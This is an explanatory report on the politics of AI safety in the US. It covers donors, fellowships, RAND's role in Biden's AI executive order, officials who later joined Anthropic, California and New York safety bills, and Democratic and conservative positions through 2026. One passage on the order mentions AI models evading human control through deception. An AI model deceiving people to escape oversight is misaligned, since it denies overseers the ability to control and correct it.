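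The $7 million that supported Republicans is also evidence against a simple partisan reading, though it may have bought more goodwill than policy. One reader of Transformer's article on the network complained that the network had funded "MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety" against more moderate Republicans. If that is right, the money is poor evidence that those Republicans agreed with AI safety advocates, but it would still be an odd way to help Democrats.

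Other spending is easier to call partisan. Public First's spending against Evans helped Democrats take a Republican seat, and about a quarter of the tracked money from Anthropic's staff went to Rutinel, who won it. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC, spent $612,000 against Buckhout, a Republican, in the general election in North Carolina. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) describes the group as backed by tech workers and founded by Democratic organisers. But each of these Republicans was opposed by a network or donor with a stated interest in AI rules, so the spending is consistent with both partisan and policy motives.

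On the safety side, Public First based its spending mostly on candidates' positions on AI. Anthropic employees' direct donations look more partisan, because the employees consistently chose Democrats who favoured AI regulation and apparently passed over Republicans whom Public First considered worth supporting. A contest between a Republican who wanted AI safeguards and a Democrat who opposed them would better test the employees' priorities. If they gave generously to the Republican, the charge that they use AI safety to help Democrats would be much harder to sustain.

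## How close were Biden's AI offices to AI safety organisations?

Staff at RAND, a think tank that received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, helped draft the strictest part of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Three officials who shaped his AI policy later worked for or advised Anthropic. These links are real, and some critics raise fair questions about conflicts of interest, but it is much harder to show that a donor or a company decided what the government did. The best-known fellowship programme in this dispute sent more people to Republican offices in Congress than to Democratic ones.

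### The Horizon fellowships

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It said the money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technical experts in policy jobs. According to Politico, Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. The arrangement is legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in government.

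Several Horizon fellows worked for senators who were writing AI bills. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had three main partners on AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. Each of the three had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who had just proposed licences for advanced AI with the Republican Josh Hawley. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

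Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing them. But Politico found a document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, saying the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said that ideological diversity was valued and no particular worldview was expected. Horizon's website no longer had this language when Politico looked.

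Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. This objection is a good one, and it applies whichever party the senator belongs to. Open Philanthropy's description of the fellowship had listed "drafting legislation" among the tasks.

The main critics in Politico's article were academics who thought that talk of extinction distracted Congress from bias, privacy and misinformation. One of them, Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, had co-written the Biden White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He called the focus on cataclysmic risk "speculative science fiction". The accusation of partisanship came later, when the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, summarised the article and called the organisation "left-wing". It cited donations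 to Democrats by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, but no actions by the fellows themselves.

Horizon's placements do not fit the Democratic label well. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and others at the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), an advertisement for the programme, also lists placements at the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and the Foundation for American Innovation, the right-of-center think tank that Open Philanthropy once funded. Republicans have run the House since January 2023, so any group that wanted influence would have courted them, and a Democrat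 can take a job in a Republican's office. Even so, the placements rule out the idea that Horizon existed to staff the Democratic Party.

Horizon fellows could have influenced policy. One supported export controls while working for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow before introducing a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against heavy AI regulation.

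Horizon told the Examiner that its donors "span the ideological spectrum", but outsiders cannot check this. Tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, of which Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, or 39 percent. Most of the rest came through donor-advised funds, which do not have to name the people whose money they pass on.

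### RAND and the drafting of the order

RAND is a research organisation that does much of its work under government contracts. Its president, Jason Matheny, previously ran IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, and was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) he submitted to Congress. He led White House policy on technology and national security before moving to RAND in July 2022. Politico reports that CSET had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy, which supplied nearly all its funding.

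Open Philanthropy also supported Matheny at RAND. In April 2023 it gave $5.5 million for technology policy, which it describes as money for him to spend at his discretion. It lists another $14 million for biosecurity, apparently the gift that Politico put at $10 million. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* (2023) records a further $10.5 million in October 2023, the month Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The three gifts total $30 million.

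Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, made the case for RAND's influence in a September 2024 letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited a Politico report that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, and his colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, on safety. Cruz noted that the order contained all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate panel in September 2023. RAND's spokesperson said only that RAND had supplied initial recommendations for some provisions. The Examiner reports that Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" a key executive action expected the following week.

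Even by RAND's own account, it had a role in the order. The match between the order and Alstott's testimony is less conclusive than Cruz made it sound, because Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order. He may have put his ideas into the order, or he may have recommended to senators what he already knew the White House was planning. Either way, he was close to the drafting, because he had worked with Matheny in Biden's White House.

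Biden's order did not include the licensing system for advanced AI that RAND's staff had recommended. In April 2023 Alstott circulated a plan for one, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet because, RAND later said, it was not final. Matheny also recommended licensing to the House Science Committee. The omission is some evidence against the idea that RAND dictated the text, though a president would have struggled to create such a system without Congress.

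### What the order required

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large, general models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such risks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The third is a central concern of AI safety researchers and would have been unusual in earlier technology policy.

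Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from attack
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things, and what the company had done in response.

Until the department wrote its own definition, these duties covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The threshold for a cluster was 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that threshold would take 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations if it ran at its theoretical maximum the whole time.

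These rules only required companies to report. A company did not have to pass a test or get permission before releasing a model. Cruz still called section 4 a plan to control speech, enforced through "woke" safety standards. The reporting rules mostly concern weapons, hacking and self-replicating software, but his claim had some basis, because the order's definition of red-teaming mentions "discriminatory outputs" as well as dangerous ones.

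Most of the order dealt with subjects other than AI safety. *By the Numbers* (2023), from the AI research institute Stanford HAI, counted 150 requirements for federal bodies. Only 23 of them, or 15 percent, concerned safety standards and testing, critical infrastructure, cybersecurity, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Almost as many, 21, concerned hiring AI experts into government. Others covered civil rights, consumer protection, immigration and workers. The order also cited the Blueprint that Venkatasubramanian had helped to write, so his side of the argument had influenced it too.

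But a count of requirements understates what the safety advocates achieved, because making private companies disclose their most advanced work is a much bigger step than ordering a report on the labour market. The White House also seems to have cared more about section 4 than about some other parts. Stanford HAI found that 90 percent of the section's requirements had deadlines, compared with 64 percent of those on civil rights and 50 percent of those on workers. People from the AI safety network plausibly had a large influence on a small but important part of Biden's policy.

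### The AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. AISI's job was to develop tests for advanced models. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that writes technical standards. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic policy adviser, became AISI's director in February 2024.

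Paul Christiano, the appointee critics mention most, became head of AI safety that April. He had led alignment work at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* quotes a post about his view that there is a 50 percent chance of "doom" once AI systems reach human-level intelligence. This makes him a "doomer" by most definitions. But he also helped develop the method of training models on human feedback that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, and few people were better qualified to test such models for the government.

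Christiano was unusual among the institute's leaders. None of the six others in place by that April had made a career in research on catastrophic AI risk. They included Elham Tabassi, who came from the standards agency itself, and Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist. The institute also had little power to impose anyone's views, since it tested models with the companies' agreement and could not block their release. The Trump administration later kept the institute under a new name.

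### From the White House to Anthropic

By May 2025 Anthropic had hired two of Biden's officials, Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, and Ben Buchanan was advising it. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that officials at a White House meeting had criticised the company for hiring former Biden staff, including Kelly and Chhabra, although it also employed people who had worked for Republicans. The table adds the other people critics name most often.

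| Person | Position under Biden | Link to AI safety groups or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Led White House policy on technology and national security, March 2021 to June 2022 | Founding director of CSET; president of RAND from July 2022; trustee of Anthropic from September 2023 |
| Ben Buchanan | Joined the White House in 2021; later special adviser on AI | Came from CSET; adviser to Anthropic by May 2025 |
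| Tarun Chhabra | Coordinator for technology and national security at the National Security Council | At Anthropic by May 2025 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | National Economic Council; director of AISI from February 2024 | Head of Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic from March 2025 |
| Jeff Alstott | Worked in the White House with Matheny | At RAND by April 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety at AISI from April 2024 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center |

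The Daily Beast gives the White House positions of Buchanan, Chhabra and Kelly. Buchanan's case shows that a link can easily look worse than it was. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny hired him from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the same law that Horizon uses. But Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so his pay came from taxpayers rather than Open Philanthropy. He told the Examiner that he had complied with all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

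Buchanan was a main architect of Biden's limits on exports of advanced chips, and his later employer, Anthropic, urged the Trump administration to keep them. But these limits are a poor example of a Democratic policy, because many Republicans who worry about China, including Banks, also want to restrict chip exports.

David Sacks asked on X in March 2026 where the "Biden AI staffers" had gone and answered "Anthropic". But Pirate Wires looked at 35 former Biden staff who had worked on AI policy and found that most of the leading ones had moved to universities and think tanks. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group on the left that wants to keep people from the AI industry out of any future Democratic administration, made a wider count. Its *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) identifies more than 100 former senior officials in the industry, including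 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, nine at Meta and three at Palantir. Anthropic's 14 are a lot for its size compared with Meta's nine, but OpenAI hired more, and its president was helping to fund the campaign against strict AI regulation. Hiring Biden's officials is therefore weak evidence of a company's view of AI safety.

### How unusual is this?

Outside funders paid for staff in Biden's science office before Horizon sent anyone to Washington. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid the salary of Marc Aidinoff, who became the office's chief of staff. Schmidt had large investments in AI companies. Venkatasubramanian told Politico that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook". Horizon and Open Philanthropy pointed to older programmes that place technologists in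 Congress, such as TechCongress and the fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Zwetsloot argued that the government needs such programmes because it employs too few technical experts.

The Trump administration's ties to AI investors are at least as close. In December 2024 Marc Andreessen said he was spending half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, to help with appointments and policy, according to the Revolving Door Project. Sacks was an investor, and the adviser Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz. *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) describes the firm as a key adviser to White House officials and Republican congressional aides. A former White House official told Bloomberg that the firm's chief lobbyist could veto any proposal on AI. That is one anonymous person's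 judgement, but nobody has made as strong a claim about any one AI safety lobbyist under Biden.

If such ties proved control, they would also prove that Andreessen Horowitz controls Trump's AI policy. The ties alone therefore can't show that AI safety was unusually partisan or corrupt, though both administrations could have listened too much to people with an interest in the outcome.

### From links to control

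A donor can gain influence by changing what people think or by supporting people who already agree. The second seems more likely here. Matheny had a long career in national security before Open Philanthropy gave RAND any money for him to spend, and the Examiner's own article on Buchanan concedes that donors often choose people who share their aims. Such support still matters because it gives people with certain views more staff, research and invitations to testify than they would otherwise have had.

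Proof of control would be something like a message from a funder asking for particular wording, or a grant that depended on a particular recommendation. The Examiner describes nothing like this in the personnel documents it obtained. RAND, like most think tanks, says its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions.

Kelly, Chhabra and Buchanan joined Anthropic after they had made policy, so their jobs there don't prove that the company was directing them earlier. An official may favour a company in the hope of a job there, but that suspicion applies equally to the 22 who went to OpenAI.

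Two overlaps in 2023 matter more than the later hires because they existed while the White House was preparing the order. Luke Muehlhauser recommended the April gift to RAND, and by October he was also one of Anthropic's four directors. Matheny joined the trust that helps to oversee Anthropic in September, while RAND, which he led, was advising the White House on rules for companies like Anthropic. Open Philanthropy said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and RAND said it had reviewed Matheny's position for conflicts and called him "financially disinterested". Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, did have a financial interest. He promised to put any returns into philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity.

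These are conflicts of interest, or close to it, and stricter disclosure rules would have been sensible. Whether they distorted policy depends on whether the order favoured Anthropic. Open Philanthropy argued that rules for frontier models burden the richest companies and exempt startups. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic because few others could comply. She was probably right about strict licensing, but the order's reporting duties were much lighter, and a startup below the computing threshold had nothing to report about its model.

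### Did Biden's officials plan for two or three companies?

Andreessen's allegation about his meetings in May 2024 is far more serious than any of this. In the version he told Bari Weiss, officials said that AI startups were "not going to be allowed to exist", according to MRC Free Speech America. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes his firm's list of the people it met, which includes Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. Their seniority supports Andreessen's claim to have heard from the top of the administration, but the list does not show which of them, if any, made the remarks.

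A direct public answer from any of the three is hard to find, but the administration's written policy contradicts the alleged plan. In the order he had signed seven months earlier, Biden promised a "fair, open, and competitive ecosystem" for AI so that small developers could "continue to drive innovation". He also warned about dominant firms using chips, computing power and data to disadvantage competitors. Public Citizen's *EO on AI*, which lists the order's tasks, includes an instruction to the Small Business Administration to prioritise funding for small businesses' AI work. Officials can say one thing in public and another in private, so this doesn't refute Andreessen, but his account needs more support than his own memory.

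Part of what Andreessen heard may have been a forecast. Training a frontier model costs so much that an official could easily have predicted that only two or three companies would manage it, and many investors would have agreed. But Andreessen also says the officials told him "We're going to protect them from competition", which an ordinary prediction doesn't explain.

What he heard may also have reflected the debate over licensing. Alstott's plan referred to limiting the "proliferation" of advanced systems, Sam Altman had asked Congress to introduce licensing, and Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed it in the Senate. Strict licensing could have left the market to a handful of companies. But not all AI safety supporters wanted it; Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Biden never imposed it. The closest the federal government has come so far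 was in June 2026, when Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, placed export controls on Anthropic that, according to Axios, had the effect of a licensing regime.

No recording or minutes of the May 2024 meetings seem to be public. Biden's White House records open to freedom of information requests in January 2030, five years after he left office, and should include any notes his staff took.

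## Do Democrats and the left support AI safety?

Democrats split in 2024 over California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have been the first strict state law on AI safety. Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator who wrote it, said it drew heavily on Biden's executive order. Nancy Pelosi and eight other House Democrats from California opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. Elon Musk, who had endorsed Trump that July, supported it. Democratic leaders have since moved much closer to the safety advocates, though some of the advocates' harshest critics are still on the left.

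### The fight over SB 1047

SB 1047 used the same computing threshold as Biden's order, 10²⁶ operations, and covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. But it demanded far more of developers. They would have had to write a safety plan before training such a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* says they would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", including biological weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

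Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, call the bill bipartisan, which overstates its Republican support. LegiScan's *Roll Call* lists four sponsors, all Democrats. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* names the 48 Assembly members who voted for it in August 2024, and only two, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, were Republicans. In the state Senate, the votes against it rose from one in May to nine in August. Still, Democrats held more than three-quarters of the seats in both chambers, so any bill needed mostly Democratic votes to pass.

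The Democrats who opposed the bill included prominent members of Congress. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, led seven colleagues in asking Newsom to veto it. They included Ro Khanna, a progressive, and Lou Correa, a moderate. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) quotes their complaint that it was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks". They also thought that methods for measuring AI risks were too immature to write into law. Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" in a statement that Longterm Wiki reproduces. California had 40 Democrats in the House at the time, so most of them did not get involved.

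Safety groups did not treat these Democrats as allies. In *Setting the Record Straight*, an open letter from the youth group Encode Justice, Gandhi accused them of obstructing a state while Congress was deadlocked on AI. After the veto, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a safety group headed by Brad Carson, pressed the same Democrats to pass the parts of the bill they had said they liked, such as whistleblower protections, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*.

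The bill's supporters were just as mixed. Musk wrote that California "should probably pass" it, in a post that iSideWith quotes. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Vitalik Buterin also supported it. OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for substantial changes and, after getting many of them, said that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs.

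In his veto message, Newsom criticized the bill partly for covering too little. He objected that it regulated only the largest models, regardless of how people used them, and warned that smaller ones might prove equally dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe to act. Lofgren welcomed the veto and argued that Congress should handle the issue, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). Lobbying by technology companies may have mattered more to Newsom than any of his stated reasons, but he did not reject the idea of an AI safety law.

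### What changed with SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom then turned to outside experts, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047. Their June 2025 report favored more disclosure by developers, and Wiener built SB 53 around that idea. The new bill kept published safety plans and whistleblower protections and added incident reports, but dropped the annual audits, the shutdown requirement and the duty of reasonable care. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

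In New York, as in California, a Democratic governor accepted an AI safety law only once it required much less of the companies. Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, wrote the RAISE Act, which originally barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's SB 53.

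The other change was in Washington, where Trump and his allies tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. This gave Democrats a new reason to defend state laws. Matsui (2025), a Democratic congresswoman from Sacramento, attacked the proposed ban on state AI laws in a November letter that cited Newsom's approval of SB 53. But a Democrat could oppose the ban to protect state laws on deepfakes or hiring software, without worrying much about catastrophic risk.

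### Reid Hoffman and the industry's Democrats

Reid Hoffman, a Democratic donor, has defended Anthropic but does not share the views of people who want to restrain AI. In an October 2025 post, he called the company "one of the good guys" and praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI for trying to deploy AI safely. Nolan reports that Greylock, the venture capital firm where Hoffman is a partner, has invested in Anthropic. Hoffman joined Microsoft's board in 2017 and later co-founded an AI company, Inflection. In *Superagency*, a 2025 book he wrote with Greg Beato, he calls himself a "bloomer". He expects AI to do great good if companies release it to the public in stages and learn from the results, and he argues against "doomers" who want to stop it.

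Some safety advocates like Anthropic for similar reasons, and Hoffman does think companies should take care, but that doesn't make him a funder of the AI safety movement. When Hoffman defended Anthropic, Sacks called him the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, which is a complaint about party politics rather than AI.

The industry has other allies in the party. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that calls itself center-left, opposed SB 1047. Leading the Future supported Joseph Morelle of New York, but this apparently did not make him an opponent of regulation. In September he said AI should be one of the next Congress's top priorities (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). The same article quotes an anonymous senior House Democrat who dismissed the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's warning about human extinction with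 "I think he's wrong".

### The left's case against AI safety

The House Democrats' letter against SB 1047 echoed Timnit Gebru's complaint that AI safety takes money and attention from present harms, though the letter was about lawmakers' attention. The evidence from California doesn't support the claim about lawmakers' attention very well. In August 2024, about 30 other AI bills were still moving through the legislature, including one on AI-generated child abuse images and one on tools for detecting AI content. Several of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some of those bills. The complaint about money is harder to answer, because money a foundation gives to AI safety isn't available for other causes.

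A second criticism is that AI safety serves the AI companies. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) made this argument in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-wing magazine *The American Prospect* the day after Trump's "hoax" posts. They suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending investors' money so quickly. They also warn that letting the biggest companies coordinate their pace would create a cartel, and would prefer the government to use existing laws. Much of their argument resembles David Sacks's.

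Defenders reply that many advocates ask for policies that would cost AI companies a lot of money. *High Tech, High Minded*, an article in the student magazine Brown Political Review, mentions a complete pause, a regulator modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, and "windfall clauses" that would make AI companies give away much of their earnings. It also argues that Open Philanthropy had no financial interest because it made grants rather than investments, but its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had personally invested in Anthropic. SB 1047 is better evidence for the defense, because the Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill and OpenAI and Meta opposed it. But SB 1047 would have imposed legal requirements with outside audits. A slowdown that the companies arrange among themselves is much easier to abuse, and Wimbish and Dayen are right to be suspicious of one.

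Other critics attack the philosophy. They group effective altruism and longtermism with transhumanism and several related beliefs under the acronym TESCREAL, and see a wealthy technical elite claiming to know what is best for humanity's distant future. *High Tech, High Minded* describes one of their warnings, that a false alarm about extinction could excuse terrible policies, just as Paul Ehrlich's predictions of disaster from overpopulation helped justify mass forced sterilization in developing countries. The article replies that many effective altruists want people to take extinction more seriously without giving up basic moral rules. That is a fair description of many of them, but it leaves the worry about unelected donors largely unanswered. That worry matters less for a law such as SB 1047, which actors and women's groups could support without any view on the distant future.

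### How Democratic leaders took up AI risk in 2026

The clearest change came in September 2026, when dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action after Coxon quit Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said on 13 September that lawmakers must "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). Basu (2026) reported in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a top priority.

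On 16 September, 107 House Democrats, about half of the party's House members, asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a seven-week recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Katherine Clark, the second-ranking House Democrat, said this was "not a Republican or Democratic issue" (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*). The issue was also convenient for Democrats, with an election less than two months away, and many of them spoke of tackling it in 2027 if they won.

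But Democrats were calling for action before Trump called the danger a hoax, so they were not simply taking the opposite side from him. Solender's report on the calls appeared three days before Trump's statement, and Jeffries spoke the day before it. Safety advocates had been asking for testing and disclosure since at least 2023, when many of these politicians showed little interest. The sequence suggests Democrats adopted an existing cause under pressure from alarming events and an approaching election.

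Progressives went furthest. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Sanders also wanted the party's presidential hopefuls to take it up, saying that candidates had "got to start talking about it now" (Wu 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the party, addressed AI systems that automate AI research, a central worry of AI safety researchers, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*.

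After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, their incoming members began preparing AI bills, according to *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (Wilkins, 2026). By 20 November, Senate Democrats were debating the quickest way to pass safeguards (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026).

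### Have the parties moved apart?

Democratic leaders have come to support AI safety. In 2024 Pelosi opposed the main AI safety bill in the country, but by September 2026 Jeffries was demanding legislation. By then Trump was rejecting new rules, and Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves. The gap between the parties is smaller among ordinary members, and its size depends on what one counts.

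| Measure | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors of SB 1047, 2024 | 4 | 0 |
| Votes for SB 1047 in the California Assembly, August 2024 | 46 | 2 |
| Letter asking for House votes on AI safeguards, September 2026 | 107 | 0 |
| Leading sponsors of the Sanders–Casar ban, September 2026 | 2, counting Sanders | 0 |
| Leading sponsors of four bipartisan federal proposals, September 2026 | 4 | 4 |
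| Founding members of the House AI safety caucus, November 2026 | 19 | 7 |

The four bipartisan proposals pair Lori Trahan with Jay Obernolte, Richard Blumenthal with Josh Hawley, Ted Lieu with Nathaniel Moran, and Amy Klobuchar with John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate. They range from public safety plans to a compulsory "kill switch". None had enough support to pass, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The caucus figures come from Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026). Fewer than 10 percent of House Democrats helped found the caucus, so membership is a poor measure of either party's opinion.

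Votes in Congress would be better evidence, but there have been few. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. That vote was about who should regulate AI, and senators from both parties had many reasons besides catastrophic risk to support removing the ban.

### Do Democrats want what safety advocates want?

Democrats still disagree about what the rules should be. When Trahan and Obernolte released a draft in June 2026 that would override state laws on AI development for three years, a House Democratic commission led by Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer rejected it the same day. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that the AFL-CIO, the main federation of US labor unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed the override. ARI, a safety group, was on the same side as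 these two institutions of the left. But Trahan was offering requirements for frontier developers that many safety advocates want, and three months later Jeffries cited her work as an example of the party's work on AI.

Sanders's plans fit the charge of a left-wing agenda better. Besides the ban, he proposed in June that the federal government take a 50 percent stake in major AI companies and use the proceeds for dividends, Medicare and education. Public ownership is an old aim of the left, and neither testing nor disclosure requires it, so a critic could reasonably object to presenting it as a safety measure. But Trump told reporters the same week that he would discuss government stakes with AI companies, so that the American public "essentially becomes a partner".

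## Who on the right wants AI safety regulation?

In May 2026, more than 60 of Donald Trump's supporters asked him to stop AI companies from releasing their most powerful models without government approval. Biden's executive order had demanded much less, requiring companies only to report on their models and tests. The signers belong to a loose alliance of populists, religious conservatives and Republican activists, and their campaign clearly weakens the claim that AI safety is a Democratic project. Critics can reply that these conservatives have little influence in their own party, or that AI safety's usual donors are funding them.

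### The letter to Trump

Humans First, which describes itself as a conservative social movement, sent the letter on Friday, 15 May 2026, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the signatories asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems. They wanted the government to treat these systems as seriously as nuclear materials and aircraft, because the systems could help people design bioweapons, break into infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. They wrote that the companies could not be trusted "to police themselves", according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026).

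The best-known signatory was Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, who hosts the *War Room* podcast. Another was Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First and helped organize the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. About three dozen of the others were church leaders. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also lists Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, so at least one established AI safety organization took part.

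Several companies, including Google, Microsoft and xAI, had already agreed to show the government their best models before release. The letter's proposal would have made this compulsory and let officials refuse approval. Axios reported that most of the White House wanted light regulation, and that even officials who favored testing had backed away from requiring approval. The Decoder reported that the signatories wanted Trump to act by executive order, but a compulsory approval system would probably need a law.

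### Bannon and the nationalists

Bannon's usual argument is about work. In *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (Mitchell 2026), an article for the conservative Daily Signal, he says that AI is keeping people in their twenties out of administrative, managerial and junior technology jobs, and that this is losing Trump young voters. He also complains that the White House technology office is "basically captive" to rich technology investors.

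Joe Allen, who works with Bannon on *War Room*, objects to advanced AI on religious grounds. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes him calling it one of "the most blasphemous endeavors" because its builders want to copy the human mind and then create something greater, "a de facto God". He told Mitchell that AI could not yet take Americans' jobs on a large scale but might if it kept improving. He wants states to "throw sand in the gears" of harmful AI.

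These complaints reached a wider audience at the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri attacked the AI industry's transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to exceed human limits. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who later signed the letter to Trump, warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

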